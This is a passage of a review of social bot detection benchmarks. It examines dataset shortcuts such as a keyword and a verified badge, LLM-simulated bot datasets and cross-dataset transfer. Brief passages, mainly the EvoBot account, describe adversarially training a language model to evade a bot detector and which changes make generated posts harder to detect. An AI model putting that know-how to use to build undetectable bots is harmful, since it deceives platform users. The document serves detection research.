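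| Dataset | Bots | Humans | Language model | Source of the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotSim-24 | 1,000 | 1,907 | GPT-4o-mini | Reddit, 2023–24 |
| EvoBot | Labelled bots from 12 communities in TwiBot-22, with new tweets | Labelled humans from the same communities | Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | TwiBot-22 |
| GraphMind | 1,000 | 1,000 | Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | TwiBot-20 |

To build BotSim-24, Qiao and colleagues downloaded a year of posts and comments from six news forums on Reddit. They gave each bot an invented age, gender, education and location, in proportions based on Reddit's users, and the goal of spreading false stories about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict or American politics while also discussing ordinary news. The bots could draw on real articles from outlets such as the BBC and on fact-checking sites. At each step, a program gave GPT-4o-mini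 the bot's goal, the current state of the forum and relevant earlier posts, and the model's output determined whether the bot posted, commented or kept browsing. The researchers also matched the bots' activity to that of real users on six measures, including how often they posted and their ratio of posts to comments.

Only the bot labels are certain here. Qiao and colleagues filtered and annotated real accounts from 2023 and 2024 to get the humans, and some Reddit users may already have been bots driven by language models by then. The human posts were written before the simulation began, so none of them could be a reaction to a simulated bot. If the bots receive replies only from one another, a graph-based detector could use this to find them.

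**EvoBot.** Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, trained a language model to evade a detector that was learning at the same time:

1. They trained Llama-2 to imitate tweets by accounts labelled human in TwiBot-22.
2. For a sample of accounts labelled as bots, the model wrote several alternative sets of tweets to suit each account's profile and neighbours.
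3. The detector scored every set, and the researchers trained the model to favour the one that looked most human over the one that looked least human.
4. They replaced the tweets of all the labelled bots with the model's new output, retrained the detector on the result, and repeated the process from the second step for four rounds.

When the researchers tested each version of the detector against the model from the same round, the F1 score fell from 0.85 at the start to 0.55 at the end. The model had become better at evading detection even though the researchers kept retraining the detector.

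In this dataset, only the origin of the tweets is certain. The profiles and follow links belong to accounts that TwiBot-22's rules and models had classed as bots, and the human class depends on the same machine-made labels. The detector is based on R-GCN, one of the graph networks used to label TwiBot-22. Kong and colleagues may therefore have trained their model to evade a detector similar to the original labeller, which could be easier than writing like a person.

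**GraphMind.** According to Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, earlier simulated bots wrote convincingly but had unconvincing networks, with many accounts connected to nobody. GraphMind is an attempt to correct this. The researchers sampled chains of follows between human accounts in TwiBot-22, in which A follows B, B follows C and so on for up to six steps, and trained a language model to explain and extend them. The model earned a reward for linking similar accounts, for passing through popular ones and for making long chains. The reward for length was

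(number of accounts in the chain − 1) / 6

The researchers then used the trained model to build the network. They grouped bots with similar profiles into communities and linked them within each community. They repeatedly picked two bots with no path between them and had the model generate a plausible chain of follows to join them. The model then selected which neighbours each bot would like or comment on, based on how close the two were meant to be. In the finished network, bots are 4.77 steps apart on average, close to the 4.7 that an earlier study found on Facebook.

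The humans in the dataset come from TwiBot-20, whose crawl recorded only about one follow link per account, so a realistic network of bots does not make the whole dataset realistic. A detector could easily pick out well-connected bots by their number of links, but that difference would reflect how the crawl collected links rather than automation.

### How older detectors scored on simulated bots

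The next table gives the accuracy of some older detectors. The figures for TwiBot-20 and BotSim-24 come from Qiao and colleagues, who trained each detector on the dataset it was tested on. The figures for GraphMind come from Bu and colleagues. The last row is calculated from the number of accounts in each class.

| Detector | Main input | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 | GraphMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Profile features | 85% | 74% | 73% |
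| Wei and Nguyen's neural network | Text | 71% | 51% | 51% |
| GCN | Graph network | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| GAT | Graph network | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| S-HGN | Graph network | 85% | 88% | 71% |
| BotRGCN | Graph network | 87% | 90% | 72% |
| Majority-class baseline | None | 56% | 66% | 50% |

The text-based detector and the SVM did worse on BotSim-24 than on traditional datasets, and the text-based detector fell below the baseline. BotRGCN had an F1 of 0.87 on both TwiBot-20 and BotSim-24, so Qiao and colleagues' conclusion that detectors which work on traditional datasets do worse on BotSim-24 does not hold for it. The simulated bots' writing and profiles were convincing enough to mislead some detectors, but many of the bots could still be identified from their connections.

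GCN's scores are weak evidence for Bu and colleagues' claim that their bots are better at evasion. GCN scored 73% on BotSim-24 and 62% on GraphMind, but the baseline fell further, from 66% to 50%, so GCN's lead over it grew from 7 points to 12. The design of the network does seem to have made the bots harder to find, because BotRGCN's accuracy fell as Bu and colleagues added parts of their method. It was 87.5% without GraphMind's two modules, 79.8% with only the one that builds follow chains, and 72.4% with both.

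The GraphMind scores need checking. Bu and colleagues write that they trained the detectors on TwiBot-22 before testing them on simulated bots, yet their figures for BotSim-24 are identical to the ones Qiao and colleagues got by training on BotSim-24. Three profile-based detectors also have exactly the same accuracy and F1 on GraphMind as on EvoBot. Such a match is very unlikely for two different datasets and suggests that somebody copied figures into the wrong row.

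### Near-perfect scores on known bots

Newer detectors do much better. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *TRACE-Bot* that their system reached 98.5% accuracy on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24. It reads profile text with GPT-2 and combines it with numerical profile data, the sequence of an account's posts, replies and retweets, and scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. The reported scores imply that the test sets contained 456 and 400 accounts, and that TRACE-Bot classified only two more accounts correctly in each than the next best detector.

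Wang and colleagues also tested each kind of information alone:

| Information used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Sequence of activity only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

TRACE-Bot did as well with profile data alone as with its full system on Fox8-23, and better on BotSim-24. This is surprising, because the distinguishing feature of these bots is that a language model writes their posts. The profiles probably reveal where each class came from. TRACE-Bot's profile data include the date an account was created. The humans in Fox8-23 come from datasets released between 2017 and 2019, so any newer account must be a bot, and Yang and Menczer found that some of the bot accounts were created in 2023. In BotSim-24, one program generated all the bot profiles, while the human profiles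 came from Reddit.

Wang and colleagues also describe BotSim-24 incorrectly. They list 1,906 bots and 1,000 humans, almost exactly the reverse of the numbers Qiao and colleagues give. If they also swapped the labels in their experiments, the accuracy would stay the same, but the precision and recall they report for bots would be those for humans.

One way to remove such traces is to pair every human message with a machine-written one. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, took 73,521 messages in 17 languages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users. For each message, they asked a language model to imitate its author and reply at the same point in the conversation, at about the same length. They gave the model a description of the author based on earlier messages and, in half of the cases, five similar conversations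 the author had taken part in. They also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the model's replies unless the author had used them. Using two models and two versions of the instructions, they produced 263,594 pairs after filtering.

The two messages in a pair share a topic, a time and a language, so a detector can't separate them by when or where the researchers found them. The labels are less certain for the Telegram half, where some of the "human" messages may be automated. The Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, before today's language models.

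Trokhymovych and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written message a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their best detector reached 0.97 on new pairs from their own dataset but only 0.71 on individual messages from Fox8-23. Two detectors trained on other collections of generated text fell further, from 0.97 and nearly 1.00 on their own kind of data to 0.58 and 0.62 on Fox8-23. The detectors had all evidently learned patterns specific to particular models or datasets that were missing from the real botnet's messages.

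Averaging the scores of all an account's messages greatly improved detection, because it combines the weak evidence in each message. The AUC of one of the new detectors rose from 0.72 for single messages in Fox8-23 to 0.99 for whole accounts, and 20 messages per account were enough for about 0.97. This result is more convincing than TRACE-Bot's score on the same accounts, because the detector was not trained on Fox8-23 and so could not have learned that dataset's peculiarities.

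Fox8-23 tests detectors on bots that revealed themselves in 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors which do well on it may struggle with today's more advanced bots, and their results support this. Messages were harder to detect when the larger of their two models wrote them, and harder still when the model was given the author's earlier conversations. An operator can make both changes cheaply.

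## Checking whether a simple rule solves the dataset

A detector can get a near-perfect score because it is good or because the dataset is easy. One way to tell is to test a very crude detector on the same dataset. Hays and colleagues came to this test because they wanted to study Twitter conversations and needed to remove the bots first. Zachary Schutzman, a team member, told Fast Company Middle East that they downloaded a dataset, "trained a simple model in Python, and got, like, 99% accuracy".

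### Running the test

The crude detector is a shallow decision tree. It asks each account at most four yes/no questions, few enough for a person to read the tree and see why it gave each verdict. To run the test on a benchmark:

1. Find the highest accuracy and F1 that anyone has published for the dataset, and note what kind of information the detector used.
2. Put the same kind of information in a table with one row per account. If the detector read tweets, give every word its own column, with a 1 for accounts that have used the word and a 0 for the rest. If it used only profiles, leave the tweets out.
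3. Train four trees, with depths of one, two, three and four questions. Score them by five-fold cross-validation, or on the official test set if the dataset has one.
4. Keep the shallowest tree whose accuracy and F1 are within 2.5% of the best tree's.
5. Compare its scores with those of the best published detector.
6. Read the questions in the tree, and look for a reason in how the researchers collected or labelled the accounts.

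An algorithm picks the questions. It tries every feature and cut-off and keeps the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. By default, scikit-learn, the software library that Hays and colleagues used, measures how mixed a group is by

impurity = 2p(1 − p)

where *p* is the share of bots. Impurity is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group with only one class.

Suppose a dataset has 50 bots and 50 humans. One question splits them into a group of 40 humans and 10 bots and a group of 10 humans and 40 bots. A second question puts 30 humans in one group and the other 20 humans and all 50 bots in the other. Either split would classify 80 accounts correctly, but the average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.32 for the first and 0.29 for the second, so the algorithm chooses the second. It favours features that isolate a batch of accounts with the same label, and a dataset assembled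 from separate batches is likely to have such features.

### Results on eleven datasets

Hays and colleagues ran the test on eleven benchmarks. The baselines below are calculated from the number of accounts in each class, and the best detectors' scores are calculated from the gaps Hays and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Tree depth | Majority-class baseline | Tree accuracy | Best detector's accuracy | Tree F1 | Best detector's F1 |
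|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 76% | 98% | 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Midterm-2018 | 1 | 84% | 97% | 98% | 0.98 | None found |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 56% | 82% | 87% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Caverlee-2011 | 2 | 54% | 91% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| PAN-2019 | 2 | 50% | 92% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Cresci-2015 | 3 | 63% | 98% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stock-2018 | 3 | 53% | 80% | None found | 0.83 | None found |
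| Gilani-2017 | 3 | 57% | 77% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Feedback-2019 | 3 | 73% | 80% | 81% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Yang-2013 | 4 | 91% | 96% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| RTbust-2019 | 4 | 51% | 71% | 93% | 0.73 | 0.87 |

On seven of the ten datasets with a published score, the tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the best detector's. The trees were at some disadvantage, because many of the best detectors used features that their creators had not released.

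Accuracy makes the tree look better than it is on Yang-2013, where labelling every account human would already be 91% accurate. The tree missed many of the bots, so its F1 was low. When Hays and colleagues trained a tree on equal numbers of bots and humans from this dataset, its F1 came within 3% of the best detector's.

A simple tree may score high because the dataset is faulty or because some bots really are easy to spot. Hays and colleagues reject the second explanation because detectors trained on one dataset mostly failed on the others, and because the questions in the trees often reflected how researchers had gathered the accounts.

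### Three shortcuts

One decision tree for Cresci-2017 checks only whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake" and, if it has, labels it human. The human accounts came from a study of natural disasters that used the word to find them. The spam bots promoted a mayoral candidate or Amazon products, so they were unlikely to use it.

The rule is useless outside the dataset because it would classify an automated earthquake alert as human and label most people who have never tweeted about earthquakes as bots. Yet it scores within two points of the neural network by Kudugunta and Ferrara, which took tweet text as input and could have learned the same rule.

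Removing the word would not fix the dataset, because Hays and colleagues found another single question that reaches 98%. Dropping the older spam bots, as *RoGBot* did, doesn't help either, because the human accounts, not the bots, share the word.

In Caverlee-2011, spam accounts approached the decoys from December 2009 onwards, and nearly all of them were new, while the human accounts could be any age. A decision tree that relies heavily on the creation date classifies 91% of accounts correctly with two questions.

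New accounts are probably more likely to be spam, so this shortcut has some basis, but the cut-off is specific to the dataset. A detector that learned to flag accounts created after late 2009 would now flag almost every account on X.

In TwiBot-20, the decision tree classifies verified accounts as human and all others as bots. This works because verified accounts were automatically labelled human, and because the crawl started from well-known accounts whose neighbours were also likely to be verified. The automatic label also kept verified accounts in the dataset, whereas an unverified person's account could be removed if the annotators disagreed about it.

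The tree's scores reveal how common the badge is. The rule catches 100% of the bots, because no verified account has a bot label. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, so it must clear about 60% of the humans:

(100% + 60%) / 2 = 80%

About 60% of the humans in TwiBot-20 are therefore verified, and the rule calls the other 40% bots. Of every 100 accounts, about 56 are bots, 26 are verified humans and 18 are unverified humans. If the best detector, at 87% accuracy, classified all 26 verified humans correctly, it got 61 of the other 74 accounts right, or 82%. Calling all 74 bots would score 76%, so the best detector may have been only six or seven points better than that on the accounts that annotators had to judge.

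The badge also changed meaning in 2023, when Twitter withdrew the badges it had given to notable people and began reserving them mainly for paying subscribers. A detector that learned from TwiBot-20 to treat badge holders as human would now miss any bot whose operator pays for a badge, and might flag a journalist who has lost theirs. Detectors still use verification status. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, include it and account age among the inputs to a new detector, which they test on TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22.

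### Datasets that resisted

The tree fell furthest behind the best detector on RTbust-2019. It did not use the time between an account's retweets, which the best detector used and which Mazza and colleagues had used to find the bots. Hays and colleagues expect a simple rule that used this timing to do much better, so the gap is only weak evidence that the dataset is hard.

Feedback-2019 consists of accounts that users said Botometer had misjudged. Hays and colleagues suggest that this selection is too complicated to reproduce with a few questions, since an account could be misjudged for many reasons. The best detector was barely more accurate than the tree but had a much higher F1, 0.70 against 0.55. The dataset has only 139 bots, so each round of cross-validation tests the tree on about 28, and a few of them can noticeably change the score.

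Hays and colleagues do not explain why a simple rule did not solve Gilani-2017. A likely reason is that its bots and humans came from the same live stream of tweets and the same ranges of follower counts, so an account's source and follower count reveal less about its label than in other datasets. Mistakes by the four students who labelled the accounts could also have made the labels harder to predict.

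Label noise complicates every result of this kind. A low score for the tree rules out an obvious shortcut but does not show that the labels are right, because the tree would also score low if the labels were random.

### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues, who include creators of several of these datasets, object that the trees are "a textbook example of information leakage". Leakage means training a model on information it would not have when judging a new account. These critics argue that a tree has an unfair advantage if it exploits the keyword a research team used to find humans, because someone looking for unknown bots can't know that keyword.

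Anyone who looks at an account can see the words it has tweeted, its creation date and its badge. The connection between these features and the label doesn't carry over to a new account, but it is in the dataset, where any detector with the same information can learn it. Cresci and colleagues write that Hays and colleagues used their knowledge of the keyword as the tree's only input. Hays and colleagues report that they trained the tree first and found out where the word came from afterwards. The order matters little for the finding, because any text-based detector trained on Cresci-2017 receives the same word. Leakage is itself a problem with the dataset, and Cresci and colleagues accept that the trees show some bias in the datasets.

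Cresci and colleagues have a better case against comparing the trees with leading detectors. Two detectors can reach the same score in different ways, and a network that scores 100% on Cresci-2017 may have learned much more about spam than the word "earthquake". They think it "safe to assume" that leading detectors work better on new data than the trees because they rely on more useful features. They did not test this, and later evidence is mixed. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026), a decision tree trained on other datasets did worse on TwiBot-20 than three graph networks, but AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, did at least as well as the networks.

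Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, tested whether more sophisticated detectors take shortcuts when they can. They created a shortcut by choosing which accounts to train on. In one experiment, all the bots in the training set wrote in a positive tone and all the humans in a negative one. They then tested the detector on accounts with the opposite pattern and on an ordinary mix. These are the results for a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model:

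| Dataset | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Shortcut training, ordinary test | Shortcut training, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 96% | 78% | 57% |
| Cresci-2017 | 90% | 63% | 29% |
| TwiBot-20 | 69% | 52% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% on TwiBot-20 means that the classifier labelled accounts almost entirely by tone. It relied most on this shortcut on the dataset where its accuracy without a shortcut had been lowest. The accuracy of BotRGCN, a graph network that received the same text along with the follow links, also fell, by an average of 30% relative to ordinary training, compared with 33% for the text-based classifier.

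The experiment doesn't show that tone is a shortcut in the original datasets, since Zheng and colleagues had to create the pattern. But it gives reason to doubt that a sophisticated detector will ignore an easy clue like the word "earthquake". Unsupervised detectors, which Cresci and colleagues offer as a counterexample, are an exception because they group similar accounts without seeing the labels, so they can't learn that a particular word or badge goes with one label.

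Hays and colleagues' own results give some support to Cresci and colleagues' defence that bots in one botnet naturally look alike. A decision tree with up to four questions identified which of seven datasets a spam bot came from with 75% balanced accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. For instance, one group tweeted mostly in Italian, and another had liked several tweets, while most spammers had liked none.

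But botnets can't explain why a decision tree could also identify which of six datasets a human account came from, with a balanced accuracy of 43%, compared with 17% for guessing. The botnet argument works better for Caverlee-2011, where the shortcut comes from the bots, than for Cresci-2017 and TwiBot-20, where the shortcuts depend on the human class. Even for Caverlee-2011, explaining why the shortcut exists doesn't make a high score on the dataset more informative.

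Their point that nobody can build a complete, unbiased sample of bots is a strong answer to Hays and colleagues' wider conclusion that the field mainly lacks better data. If a representative sample can't be built, more careful collection will improve detectors only to a limited extent. *Social Bots* (2023) also attributes poor performance on unfamiliar accounts largely to a shortage of representative datasets, and calls the cost of obtaining them overwhelming because people usually have to label the accounts.

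The argument does not apply to the three shortcuts. TwiBot-20's creators could have avoided theirs by having annotators judge verified accounts like any others, which requires no knowledge of hidden botnets. Including humans who had not tweeted about earthquakes would also have been possible without a complete sample of bots.

Datasets with accounts that are around ten years old are still worth examining because researchers still use them, though Cresci and colleagues also question their value. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta (2026) trained detectors on TwiBot-20, Cresci-2017 and Caverlee-2011, the same three datasets whose shortcuts Hays and colleagues had explained. Without further training, these detectors then competed with people at recognising bots in an experiment.

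### Newer datasets

Nobody appears to have published the full test for TwiBot-22, Fox8-23 or BotSim-24, but other results give some idea of what it would find.

The verified badge isn't enough to separate bots from humans in TwiBot-22. Even if all the verified accounts are labelled human, they make up only 11% of the dataset's humans, so the rule that worked on TwiBot-20 would have a balanced accuracy of no more than 56%. Other simple rules based on profiles probably fail too, because SGBot's random forest did poorly on TwiBot-22 and would very likely have found any short series of questions that separated the classes. Some of the difficulty may come from wrong labels, because the labelling models were trained on so few bots.

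Fox8-23 and BotSim-24 look more vulnerable to a simple rule. TRACE-Bot, the detector by Wang and colleagues, scored almost perfectly on both with profile data alone. Without the profile data, its accuracy fell to 93% on Fox8-23 and 78% on BotSim-24. It also needed few examples, reaching an F1 of 0.90 on Fox8-23 with a tenth of the labelled training data, as one would expect if the difference between the classes is simple. BotRuler, a rule-based detector that looks at signs such as how often an account posts, did little better than chance on either dataset because it called almost every account a bot. Its rules for familiar signs of automation therefore do not capture the profile differences that TRACE-Bot uses.

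The BotSim-24 result is particularly surprising because Qiao and colleagues had disguised its bots' profiles to defeat earlier profile-based detectors. But TRACE-Bot is a neural network that also uses the profile text, so its score doesn't show how many splits a decision tree would need or which features it would split on. For Fox8-23, account creation date is the obvious feature to try first, since the human accounts all come from older datasets.

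*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* comes close to this test but doesn't draw the same conclusion. Its random forest classified 92% of 2,432 accounts correctly from account data such as age, followers and the badge, but only 77% from text. Almost none of the bots have the badge, so a rule using it alone would classify about 69% of accounts correctly, slightly more than the 67% that a simpler model got from text. The human accounts are also almost 1,000 days older on average. If the ages in each class follow a bell curve, a single cut-off at about five years would classify around 78% of accounts correctly.

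The paper presents these differences as signals that a bot operator can't easily fake, and shows that they still work after someone rewrites the bots' tweets. A shortcut would also pass this test, because rewriting a tweet doesn't change when an account was created. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how the original collectors chose the human accounts, which the dataset doesn't document.

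### What a dataset's builder can do

The simplest remedy is to delete or mask the feature, for example by removing the badge from every profile in TwiBot-20. However, other features often reveal the same information. Verified accounts in 2020 tended to have many followers, so a detector could still recognise most of them from their follower counts. Builders should therefore retrain the trees after each deletion and check which feature they split on next. For TwiBot-20, it would be safer to report a separate score on the unverified accounts, which anyone with the dataset can do without new data or labels.

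Rewriting the text is a more elaborate form of masking. Zheng and colleagues had a language model change the tone of tweets while altering as few words as possible, then trained detectors on a mixture of original and rewritten tweets. This raised accuracy on the reversed test for TwiBot-20 from 5% to 29%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten texts raised accuracy to 42%, which is still worse than random guessing. The method requires the builder to know which feature to change, and it can't alter a creation date.

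Matching deals with the problem earlier, when the builder chooses the accounts. For each bot, the builder looks for a human account from the same source with a similar age, language and follower count. A detector then has to find some other difference. Trokhymovych and colleagues do this for text by pairing human and generated messages. But matching also removes real differences. If spam accounts are usually young because platforms soon suspend them, a detector trained on a dataset matched on age can't learn to use that fact. Matched datasets are better for finding out what a detector has learned than for estimating how it would perform on a whole platform.

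Dataset builders can publish the best shallow tree and its score with the dataset, whichever remedy they choose. Hays and colleagues recommend that detector developers also train simple, readable models alongside their complex ones, and that dataset creators report and justify how they sampled and labelled accounts. If TwiBot-20 had come with a note that a rule checking only the badge scores 82%, readers would have known that a new detector with 87% was five points better than a very simple rule.

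## Testing detectors on data they were not trained on

A detector that looks for the word "earthquake" will do well on test accounts from Cresci-2017, and one that looks for the badge will do well on those from TwiBot-20. To find out whether a detector has learned anything more useful, researchers have to test it on accounts collected or labelled differently. Its performance on those accounts is called transfer.

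### Five ways to choose the test accounts

Researchers use five main procedures, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

1. A random split of one dataset can reveal that a detector has memorised individual accounts. It can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut is in both parts.
2. A split by community trains the detector on one part of a dataset's follow network and tests it on another. It can reveal that the detector depends on one group's topics or habits, but the collection method and the labelling stay the same.
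3. Training on one dataset and testing on another changes the collection method and the labelling too, so it can expose shortcuts. A low score may also mean that the training dataset had too few kinds of bot.
4. Leaving one dataset out makes that excuse weaker, because the detector trains on all the other datasets together.
5. Testing on later data uses accounts collected after the training accounts. This is closest to real use, but a low score could be due to changes in the bots, the platform or the way researchers build datasets.

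Some new detectors are still tested only with a random split. In *FISSION*, Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish (2026) acknowledge that high scores within one dataset can fail to carry over to others, but they test their Twitter detector only by cross-validation on Cresci-2015, where its accuracy is 99.2%. The median human account in that dataset has 864 recorded posts, compared with 23 for the median bot, and a random split preserves this difference in both the training and test data.

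### Splitting a dataset into communities

*TwiBot-22* compares detectors across ten communities from its dataset, each with 5,000 bots and 5,000 humans. Five are built around well-known accounts such as @BarackObama and @ladygaga, and the other five around users who tweeted similar hashtags. The paper trains each detector on one community, tests it on all ten, and averages the accuracy over every combination. BotRGCN, a graph network, had the highest average, 3.66 points above the next best detector. *TwiBot-22* concludes that using the follow network might help detectors work on communities they were not trained on.

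However, one graph network, GAT, averaged 2.55 points lower across the ten communities than a random forest based on *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018). On ordinary random splits, GAT was more accurate than the forest, by 5.9 points on TwiBot-20 and 3.8 points on TwiBot-22.

*Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) tested detectors on ten communities in MGTAB, counting only results from communities the detector had not trained on. Graph networks trained in the usual way transferred poorly. Those that first learned general patterns in the network without using labels did better. However, all ten communities were labelled by the same process, which itself used graph networks, so a detector that copied those networks' mistakes would appear to transfer well.

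### Leaving one botnet out

Echeverría and colleagues suspected that detectors were learning the peculiarities of particular botnets. They gathered about 1.5 million bots in 20 classes, including fake followers, job spammers and 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. Their best detector, which used 30 features of profiles and tweets, was 97.8% accurate on a random split. They then tested it on classes it had never seen:

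1. They drew 500 random accounts from each of the larger classes and added an equal total number of humans.
2. They removed one class and trained the detector on the rest.
3. They measured what share of the removed class the detector caught.
4. They repeated this 100 times for each class, with new random samples.

On average, the detector caught 57.5% of the unseen bots, with results ranging from 98% for one class to 0.7% for another. The test contained no human accounts, so these figures measure only recall, and a detector that called every account a bot would have scored 100%.

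Echeverría and colleagues compare the 57.5% with 94.3% for a detector trained on every class. But the second figure hardly varies between classes, which suggests that it is accuracy on the whole test set, including humans. In a follow-up experiment that gives a fairer comparison, they moved a few accounts at a time from the class left out of training into the training set and measured the share of that class's remaining accounts that the detector caught. The averages in the last row are calculated from the results for all 13 classes.

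| Missing class | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bursty" bots, which posted a few links and fell silent | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Star Wars bots | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| A group of newer spam bots from Cresci-2017 | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| A group of older spam bots from Cresci-2017 | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Bots caught by decoy accounts | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |
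| Average of 13 classes | 58% | 75% | 83% | 92% |

Only eight examples raised the detector's recall on the newer spam bots from 1% to 72%. Accounts in a botnet can be so alike that a detector can recognise the rest from a few examples. A random split puts hundreds of accounts from the same botnet in the training set, which makes those in the test set much easier to recognise.

Some of the high scores on unseen classes are weak evidence that the detector can catch new kinds of bots. The bursty bots had no followers, while nearly every human had at least one because the researchers found the humans by crawling from each account to the accounts it followed. Follower count alone could therefore separate most of the humans from these bots. The detector also caught 87% and 89% of the accounts in two classes of fake followers when it had not trained on the class being tested, but one of these classes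 seems to be part of the other. The larger class has 721 accounts, which is exactly the total number of followers from three vendors (33, 64 and 624). Removing one class probably left many of the same accounts in the training data.

Botometer, the public tool, missed different kinds of bots than Echeverría and colleagues' detector did. It gave a score above 0.5 to 99% of the newer spam bots that their detector missed, but to fewer than 3% of the bursty bots.

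### Leaving one dataset out

Hays and colleagues adapted the test to whole benchmarks. They trained a random forest on nine datasets, using four simple counts from each profile, and tested it on a tenth. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores about 50%. The second column gives, for comparison, the score of their shallow decision tree when trained on the dataset itself.

| Dataset left out | Small tree trained on this dataset | Forest on the nine datasets it trained on | Forest on the dataset left out |
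|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 80% | 78% | 55% |
| Feedback-2019 | 69% | 77% | 56% |
| RTbust-2019 | 71% | 76% | 53% |
| Midterm-2018 | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| Stock-2018 | 80% | 75% | 56% |
| Cresci-2017 | 97% | 75% | 84% |
| Gilani-2017 | 76% | 78% | 52% |
| Cresci-2015 | 98% | 78% | 83% |
| Yang-2013 | 79% | 83% | 62% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 90% | 71% | 57% |

The forest scored between 52% and 57% on six of the ten datasets. The 78% in the TwiBot-20 row appears to be its score on new accounts from the other nine datasets, not on TwiBot-20. It scored 55% on TwiBot-20 when it had not been trained on that dataset. Its accuracy and F1 there imply that it caught about a third of the bots and wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the humans as bots. The small trees could use more features, such as the badge, so poor transfer does not explain the whole gap between the second and last columns.

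The forest did well on Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017 because the two datasets share their bought followers, so those accounts stay in the training data when either dataset is left out. Hays and colleagues attribute the 77% for Midterm-2018 to the same research group having built it with similar methods. But different people built the Cresci datasets, so this result may show some genuine transfer.

A detector can be useless even if its balanced accuracy is above 50%. On Yang-2013, the forest's balanced accuracy was 62% but its ordinary accuracy was 32%. With ten humans for every bot, these figures imply that it caught about 99% of the bots but correctly classified only 25% of the humans.

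Hays and colleagues also trained the forest on each dataset alone and tested it on each of the others. Most scores were again no better than guessing. Detectors trained on other datasets often did well on Yang-2013, but a detector trained on Yang-2013 did badly on the others.

They thought it implausible that neural networks would do better, but did not test any. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* later trained five graph networks on Cresci-2015 and tested them on TwiBot-20, where calling every account a bot is 56% accurate. The middle column of the next table gives the accuracy that *TwiBot-22* reported for these networks when they were both trained and tested on TwiBot-20.

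| Graph network | Trained on TwiBot-20 | Trained on Cresci-2015 |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78% | 56% ± 16 |
| GAT | 83% | 64% ± 17 |
| BotRGCN | 86% | 63% ± 7 |
| RGT | 87% | 70% ± 9 |
| HGT | 87% | 63% ± 13 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations over five runs with different random starting points. This variation is large enough that two runs of the same network could lead to opposite conclusions about whether it transfers.

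### Scores below chance

In some of Hays and colleagues' tests, the detectors' balanced accuracy was well below 50%, which is worse than guessing. So these detectors must have learned something that was true of the training data but false of the test data.

Suppose a detector labels every account with more than 1,000 tweets a bot. In the training dataset, 80% of bots and 20% of humans have tweeted that much, so the rule catches 80% of the bots, clears 80% of the humans and has a balanced accuracy of 80%. In the test dataset, 20% of bots and 80% of humans have tweeted that much, so the rule catches only 20% of the bots, clears only 20% of the humans and has a balanced accuracy of 20%.

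This can easily happen with real datasets, since bots tweeted more than humans in some earlier studies but less than humans in TwiBot-20. Reversing the detector's predictions would restore the 80%, but only someone with labels for the new accounts would know to reverse them.

### Choosing or dividing the training data

A detector might do better on new data if datasets with misleading patterns are left out of its training. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, the paper that introduced SGBot, chose training datasets by how well the resulting detector did on other datasets. Hays and colleagues' results for Yang-2013 suggest why this could work. However, a dataset used to make that choice no longer counts as unseen. *TwiBot-22* retrained SGBot on each benchmark separately, so its comparison tested SGBot's features but not the choice of training data.

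Another idea is to train a separate classifier for each type of bot, because a detector trained on spam bots is unlikely to recognise a fake follower that never posts. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) proposed combining such classifiers, and Botometer adopted this approach.

Hays and colleagues found that small decision trees could separate most types of bot from humans, with an accuracy of 94% for fake followers, 89% for spammers and 73% for bots that posted about stocks. But a tree could also sort spam bots into their seven datasets, and another could separate two collections of bought followers with 97% accuracy using a single rule. Hays and colleagues conclude that each collection covers only a narrow part of its type, so a specialised classifier will probably miss new bots, even of the type it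 was trained on.

This evidence is indirect. Two batches of fake followers can differ in one obvious way, such as when their accounts were created, and still share traits that set both apart from real people. Training a classifier on one batch and testing it on the other would give more direct evidence.

### Detectors that look for groups

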